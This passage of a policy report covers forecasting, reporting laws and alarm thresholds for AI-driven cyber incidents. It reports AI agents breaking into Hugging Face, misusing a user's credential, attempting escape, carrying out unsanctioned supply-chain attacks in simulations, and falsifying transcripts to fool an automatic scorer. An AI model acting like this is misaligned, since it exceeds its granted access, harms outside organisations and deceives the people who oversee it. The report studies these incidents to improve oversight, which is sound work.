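Longer-term forecasts are much higher, but they cover more than cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The respondents included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. A second Metaculus question is about "an event precipitated by AI malfunction". Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is a play-money market, and its figures appear to date from 2025 or earlier.

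| Event | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack using language models before 2025 | Metaculus | At close, 2024 | 0.4% | No |
| Infrastructure disaster above $1 billion from an AI cyberattack before 2025 | Metaculus | At close, 2024 | 0.5% | No |
| AI-enabled state attack disrupts a G20 country's infrastructure before 1 July 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | At close, mid-2026 | 4% | No |
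| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | May and June 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Open |
| AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 | Metaculus | Undated | 40% | Open |
| AI incident with $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths by the end of 2026 | Manifold | 2025 or earlier | 34% | Open |

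The open forecasts are hard to reconcile. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that their event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% and 70% chances that it happens at all gives roughly 16% to 18% by 2031. The Metaculus forecast is 40% for a larger and more narrowly defined event over nearly the same period. The forecasts come from different people and perhaps different dates, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on either number alone.

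Halstead and Righetti's risk model is the closest to one for a large autonomous incident. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave, about worms that destroy or encrypt data. The survey compared a scenario in which AI stopped improving with one in which it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop, within three months, exploits powerful enough for a worm like WannaCry. The median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in the second scenario.

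The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late because of Mythos. The estimates for 2026 are also hard to check, since AI did not stop improving and nobody has shown that it met the second scenario's condition. These estimates are more useful for adjusting a base rate than as predictions.

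Some published forecasts can't be checked for accuracy because they give no probabilities or thresholds. One example is *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026), which sets out what attackers will probably gain over three periods up to 2028. A company might still find it useful for planning.

### Catastrophe bonds as a market estimate

A catastrophe bond pays investors high interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Since 2023, insurers have sold catastrophe bonds that cover cyber losses. Because investors stand to lose money, the interest rate partly reflects their estimate of the risk.

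Suppose a safe one-year bond pays 4% and a cyber bond pays 13%, but investors in the cyber bond lose everything if the event happens. The two bonds would have the same average return if the event's probability were about 8%. But investors also want to be paid for taking the risk. If they demand extra interest equal to three times their expected loss, the implied probability is only about 3%. The price is therefore closer to an upper limit on the probability than to a best estimate.

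These bonds also typically depend on insurers' losses, which include losses from incidents that didn't involve AI and exclude those of the many victims without cyber insurance. The change in a bond's price after a new AI model is released or a near miss occurs could be more informative than the price itself, if investors trade the bond often enough and nothing else has moved the market.

### Scoring the forecasts

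The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. A forecast of 75% for an event that happens scores (0.75 − 1)², or 0.06, while a forecast of 25% scores 0.56. CAUSE subtracted the Brier score from 1, so that higher was better.

The score works well over many questions but is of little use for one rare event. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of a large incident each year and another gives 10%. After a quiet year they score 0.0001 and 0.01, both of which look excellent. The quiet year favours the first forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.90, a ratio of 1.1. It would take 32 quiet years in a row to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. An incident in the first year would favour the second forecaster by 10 to 1, but the first could still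 have been right but unlucky.

Forecasters can look more skilled than they are if nearly all the questions are about rare events. In the White Hat tournament, 30 of the 31 yes-or-no questions ended in "no". Someone who knew nothing about security could have answered 3% every time and had an average Brier score of 0.03. Brooks and colleagues found that the participants did about 50% better than usual for Metaculus on yes-or-no questions, but about 50% worse on the few that asked for a number or date. The forecasters may have been good, but the easy questions probably explain much of their success. A fairer test compares them with someone who always gives the base rate.

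### Forecasting smaller events first

Brooks and colleagues recommend asking forecasters fewer questions about rare disasters and more about quantities that change gradually, which would give them results within months. For example, forecasters could predict whether a downloadable model will complete The Last Ones in at least five of ten attempts before July 2027, whether one autonomous operation will break into more than 1,000 organisations, or how many high-risk exploited flaws Google will count in a month.

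Surveys already contain some questions of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's 2026 figure will test these predictions, although much of the loss comes from fraud rather than break-ins.

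A good record of predicting small incidents, such as minor power cuts, would be poor evidence that a forecaster could predict a very large one. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion in damage, an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused, and GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI would have to overcome.

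The case for forecasting smaller events is stronger for worms, because Halstead and Righetti find one main obstacle there, developing a sufficiently powerful exploit. A forecast of when AI will overcome it bears directly on the large event. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of overcoming it within a year, and a large incident has a 10% chance if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The total probability of a large incident is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1%, or 4.6%.

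Forecasters can test their record on the 40%, but the 10% remains a judgement, and doubling it would raise the total to 8.6%. They should publish both numbers so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the untested one. If AI overcomes the obstacle and a year then passes without a large worm, forecasters should lower the 10% slightly.

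## Setting alarms and deciding who acts

A forecast can help prevent an incident only if someone sees the warning sign in time, knows how to respond and has the authority to do so. Different organisations may meet each of these conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI had the logs and Hugging Face suffered the attack, while the Californian office that collects AI incident reports says OpenAI didn't have to file one.

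### Who can see what

| Observer | What it holds | What it publishes | Speed in recent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Records of their own models' actions | Cases they choose | Two days after discovery for the Hugging Face break-in, about two months for the 2025 espionage campaign |
| Cloud and security firms | Traffic, decoy records and files from attacks | Selected cases, and data for paying customers | Seconds for a sensor alert, a week or more for an analysis |
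| AI security institutes | Test results | Assessments of some models | Seven days after release for Kimi K3, 116 days after OpenAI's own warning for Astra |
| National cyber agencies | Victims' reports and intelligence | Warnings with few details | Days for the Swiss cases |
| Insurers | Claims and losses | Loss estimates, through bodies such as the Cyber Monitoring Centre | About eight weeks for Jaguar Land Rover |
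| Independent evaluators | Whatever a company lets them see | Reports, sometimes redacted | About six weeks for the Hugging Face break-in |

Cyber agencies and security firms see attacks on many organisations, but usually after the attacks have begun. Insurance claims also come too late to give a warning. However, insurers could ask every customer which suppliers it depends on, and the answers would help to estimate how many organisations a single tampered update could reach.

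The institutes don't publish on a fixed schedule. AISI put out at least five posts between 1 and 26 October 2026, and none gave a new score for a model's hacking ability. On 28 September it had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, a finding at least as relevant to accidents as a hacking score.

Evaluators need permission to investigate an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first to establish basic facts. The narrower investigations are more useful for a warning system because other companies need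 to know within days whether their own agents could do the same thing.

### What companies must report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

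New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. IRMI explains that this period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in both California and New York, but New York can fine developers up to $3 million for later ones (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

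The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A code of practice gives its signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP. The two days start when the company becomes aware of the disruption, and it must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause (ALLAI, 2025).

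The table applies three of these deadlines to warning signs from past cases, as if the organisation that saw each sign had reported it on the last permitted day. Few of these signs would have been reportable under any of the laws, so the table compares only speed.

| Sign | Lead time | Left after 15 days | Left after 5 days | Left after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XData, before NotPetya | 40 days | 25 days | 35 days | 37 days |
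| First implant counts, before WannaCry | 24 days | 9 days | 19 days | 21 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | 14 days | None | 9 days | 11 days |
| Bulletin naming WannaCry | 7 days | None | 2 days | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 5 July | 6 days | None | 1 day | 3 days |
| First PaperCut break-in, before the full campaign | 14 hours | None | None | None |

California's reporting deadline for the first OpenAI alert would have expired on 12 July, a day after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. New York's would have expired 11 days before they entered. No reporting law would have helped with PaperCut, because only automatic data sharing between sensor networks could have been fast enough.

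Officials also need time to review a report. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review companies' reports but sets no deadline. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law doesn't mention companies that might be attacked next, so even a prompt report about OpenAI's agents might never have reached Hugging Face.

### Must a company report a near miss?

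Usually not in the United States. California's definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

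The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The Hugging Face break-in could qualify only as deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted even this, partly because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. On 10 August a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Later that month, Wijk and colleagues reported falsified transcripts, which make deception easier to argue, although the target was an automatic scorer. It is still hard to show that catastrophic risk materially increased.

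New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York's shorter deadline therefore makes no difference for a near miss that falls outside the definition. The failed escape attempt of 8 May and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July were further from meeting that definition than the break-in was.

One provision of SB 53 could reveal near misses. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But three months is longer than the period from the first failed escape attempt to the break-in. Arnold and Llerena also warn that companies have a reason to assess less if they must report their assessments but don't have to meet a minimum standard for them.

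Europe's reporting requirements are less clear. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report OpenAI filed. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report on the RubyGems attack, and Euractiv notes that the Act is vague about how severe an incident must be to require one. By October, these lab incidents had become the first test of EU enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

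Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure, even when nobody is harmed. The aim is sensible, but companies would still have to judge which events qualify. A simpler rule would be to report, within 72 hours, any case in which an agent gains access to another organisation's systems without permission. Companies would not have to decide whether the agent was being deceptive. The rule would have covered the misuse of a Hugging Face user's credential by OpenAI's agents on 13 May, if OpenAI had noticed it.

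The objection is that officials could receive more reports than they can read. A spokesperson for the Californian office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California has to make in applying the law. Restricting the rule to incidents with outside victims would keep the number of reports down, but it would miss failed attempts.

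California's AI law may soon change. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

### A watch list

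The list below combines candidate indicators from each kind of evidence. All the thresholds are proposals, and most are guesses that nobody has tested against past data.

| Measure | Source | Updated | Proposed threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per million in which an agent gains access nobody granted or contacts agents in other runs | AI companies' logs, with outside audits | Daily | Any case involving an outside organisation, or a doubling of serious cases between stages of training | Each company's head of security | Pause the runs and warn any outside organisation within a day |
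| Complete attacks on The Last Ones by a downloadable model, within 100 million tokens | AISI | At each major release | 5 of 10 attempts | AISI | Raise forecasts, and urge small organisations to fix old weaknesses |
| Organisations that one operation breaks into within 24 hours | Pooled sensor data and victims' reports | Hourly | 50 | National cyber agency | Name the product and tell users to disconnect it |
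| Organisations that one autonomous attack stops from working for a day | Victims and insurers | Daily | 10 | National cyber agency | Ask AI companies to search their logs and close the accounts involved |
| High-risk flaws that attackers exploit | Google | Monthly | 20 in a month | National cyber agency | Shorten the deadlines for installing fixes in essential services |
| Exposed machines open to an attack with a confirmed, reliable exploit | Scanning firms | Daily | 20,000 | National cyber agency | Contact the machines' owners |
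| Confirmed serious flaws unfixed for over 30 days in software used by at least 2,700 organisations | Developers and disclosure coordinators | Monthly | A doubling within a quarter | Disclosure coordinators | Send engineers and money to the maintainers |
| Reports of one product contacting an outside system that nobody recognises | Companies' security teams | Weekly | 3 in a month | National cyber agency | Investigate jointly with the product's maker |

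The test for stopped work replaces the earlier warning level of 270 organisations for a single autonomous operation, because the PaperCut campaign passed that level without any reported stoppages.

Two of the other alarms would also have gone off in 2026, one during the PaperCut campaign and the other 59 days before the break-in, over the misused Hugging Face credential. This is weak evidence that the alarms work, because both cases influenced the alarms' design.

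The response has to suit the time available. An agency that learns of 50 break-ins within an hour has no time to convene a committee, so it should write the public notice in advance and let the duty officer send it. When the warning sign is a growing backlog of unfixed flaws, the agency has time to request more money to fix them.

### When a warning justifies acting

Suppose acting costs C and avoids a loss of L if the attack comes. If the probability of the attack is p, doing nothing loses pL on average, so acting is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

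For example, a company can shut its exposed servers for a day and install every outstanding fix for £200,000. An attack would cost it £8 million, and these steps would prevent half of that loss, so L is £4 million and C/L is 5%. If the company puts the chance of an attack this month at 2%, acting would save £80,000 on average, which is less than it would cost. If a sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 then appears, the chance rises to about 7.5% and the average saving to £300,000, so the company should act.

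The company can use the same figures to set an indicator's threshold. Suppose its alarm goes off 27 times in ten years and four of those alarms are correct. Responding every time costs £5.4 million and avoids £16 million of losses, a net gain of £10.6 million. A stricter threshold gives five alarms, two of them correct, for a net gain of £7 million. The looser threshold is better even though 23 of its 27 alarms are false, because two of its 22 extra alarms are correct, or 9%, which is above the 5% needed to break even.

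Inexpensive, less disruptive responses are justified at a much lower probability of an incident than drastic ones. Saving logs and phoning a supplier might cost £1,000, so they are worth doing on weak evidence, while disconnecting a hospital's network needs strong evidence. A watch should therefore have several thresholds for each indicator, with a more expensive or disruptive response at each higher threshold.

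C is easy to underestimate. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. Some of them may have been using the models for defence. OpenAI responded more narrowly to its own alarm in August, pausing some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026).

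The rule can also fail when one organisation bears C and another suffers L. Pausing a test in June would have delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, while much of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high. This is a strong argument for letting an outsider set the threshold for tests that could harm other organisations, or for making the developer pay for the damage.

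### How a watch fails

An alarm helps only if someone who receives it can act. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. Months before the break-in, two employees had emailed top executives about security, and the executives ignored them, according to a New York Times article summarised in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*. SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against staff responsible for such risks who report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to stop a test.

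Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). However, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that small can examine one dangerous model but will struggle to watch every company's logs around the clock.

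People learn to ignore alarms that go off too often. If each of the eight indicators above gives a false alarm in 5% of months, and they do so independently, about a third of months will have at least one false alarm. At 20% each, 83% of months will. The owner of each indicator should record what share of its alarms staff investigated on time, and raise the threshold or remove the indicator if that share falls.

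Companies can also learn to satisfy the measure without reducing the danger, for example by not looking for contact between agents in separate runs and then reporting none. Fines make this worse if they punish companies for incidents rather than for failing to report them. The European Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. Auditors can help by drawing their own samples of raw logs and planting a few test incidents to see whether the company's monitors detect them.

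Companies also need to have those logs in the first place. The Commission points out that traces of the lead-up to an incident are often scattered and soon overwritten, so it expects companies to keep records before an incident happens.

A warning that describes a flaw in detail can show attackers where to look, and AI has shortened the time they need to exploit it. When Google found criminals preparing to exploit a zero-day in May 2026, it worked with the vendor before warning the public. Publishing exact alarm levels carries a similar risk. An attacker who knows that 50 break-ins a day will trigger a response can stop at 49, though staying under the limit would at least slow the attack.

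A warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm, as may have happened with BlueKeep. After a warning, a monitoring body could record what defenders did, and also leave some decoys unpatched and count the attacks on them. If the decoys are heavily attacked while real organisations escape, the warning was probably right. If nobody attacks the decoys either, it was more likely a false alarm, though attackers may have given up once most of their targets were safe.

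### Public or confidential warnings

The argument for keeping incident reports confidential is that companies will tell officials more if competitors, journalists and attackers can't read them. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public-records laws. California's legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Both states will publish anonymised summaries once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, which is far too slow for a warning.

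Publicity reaches people whom no agency knows to contact, such as the dental practice with an old server. It also brings in outside help, like the volunteers who found websites that OpenAI's agents had used. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts with much of the early analysis of the break-in. Officials need publicity too, since the EU might not have learned of the break-in without a company's blog post. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out that way, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

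Whether to warn privately or publicly depends on who can reduce the harm. If only the vendor can write a fix, little is lost by warning only the vendor. Once attackers are using the flaw, or thousands of organisations need to disconnect a product, secrecy mostly protects the attackers. A public notice can name the product and the action to take without explaining the flaw. Confidentiality should also expire, perhaps after 90 days. The body that issued the warning should then publish what it warned of and when, so that outsiders can calculate its hit rate and false-alarm rate.

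### One body or several

A central body could connect reports that look unimportant on their own. Nobody did this with the early traces of the SolarWinds attack. The body could also apply one definition, remove duplicate cases and give small organisations one place to send reports. Companies would no longer have to file under several laws with different deadlines.

But a single body can fail all at once. When AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August 2026, anyone who relied only on its scores had no replacement. A single agency also has its own habits and answers to one government, which may not want to hear that a company it favours is dangerous. Several independent bodies are less likely to make the same mistake, provided they don't all use the same evidence.

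Centralising incident reports can leave some authorities without them, as could happen in the US. California and New York can both let a company follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own. New York then requires the company to send the state a copy of each report at the same time. California's law doesn't require the federal rule to include any reporting to the state, so California could stop learning about incidents at companies based there.

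The most promising arrangement is for national agencies, institutes and approved evaluators to see the same reports and each publish its own probability. This would reveal disagreements and let others score the forecasts. The authority to act, however, should rest with individuals. Five of the eight indicators above belong to a national cyber agency, and each of the five needs one named official, with a deputy for nights and weekends, who can send the warning without waiting for the forecasters to agree.
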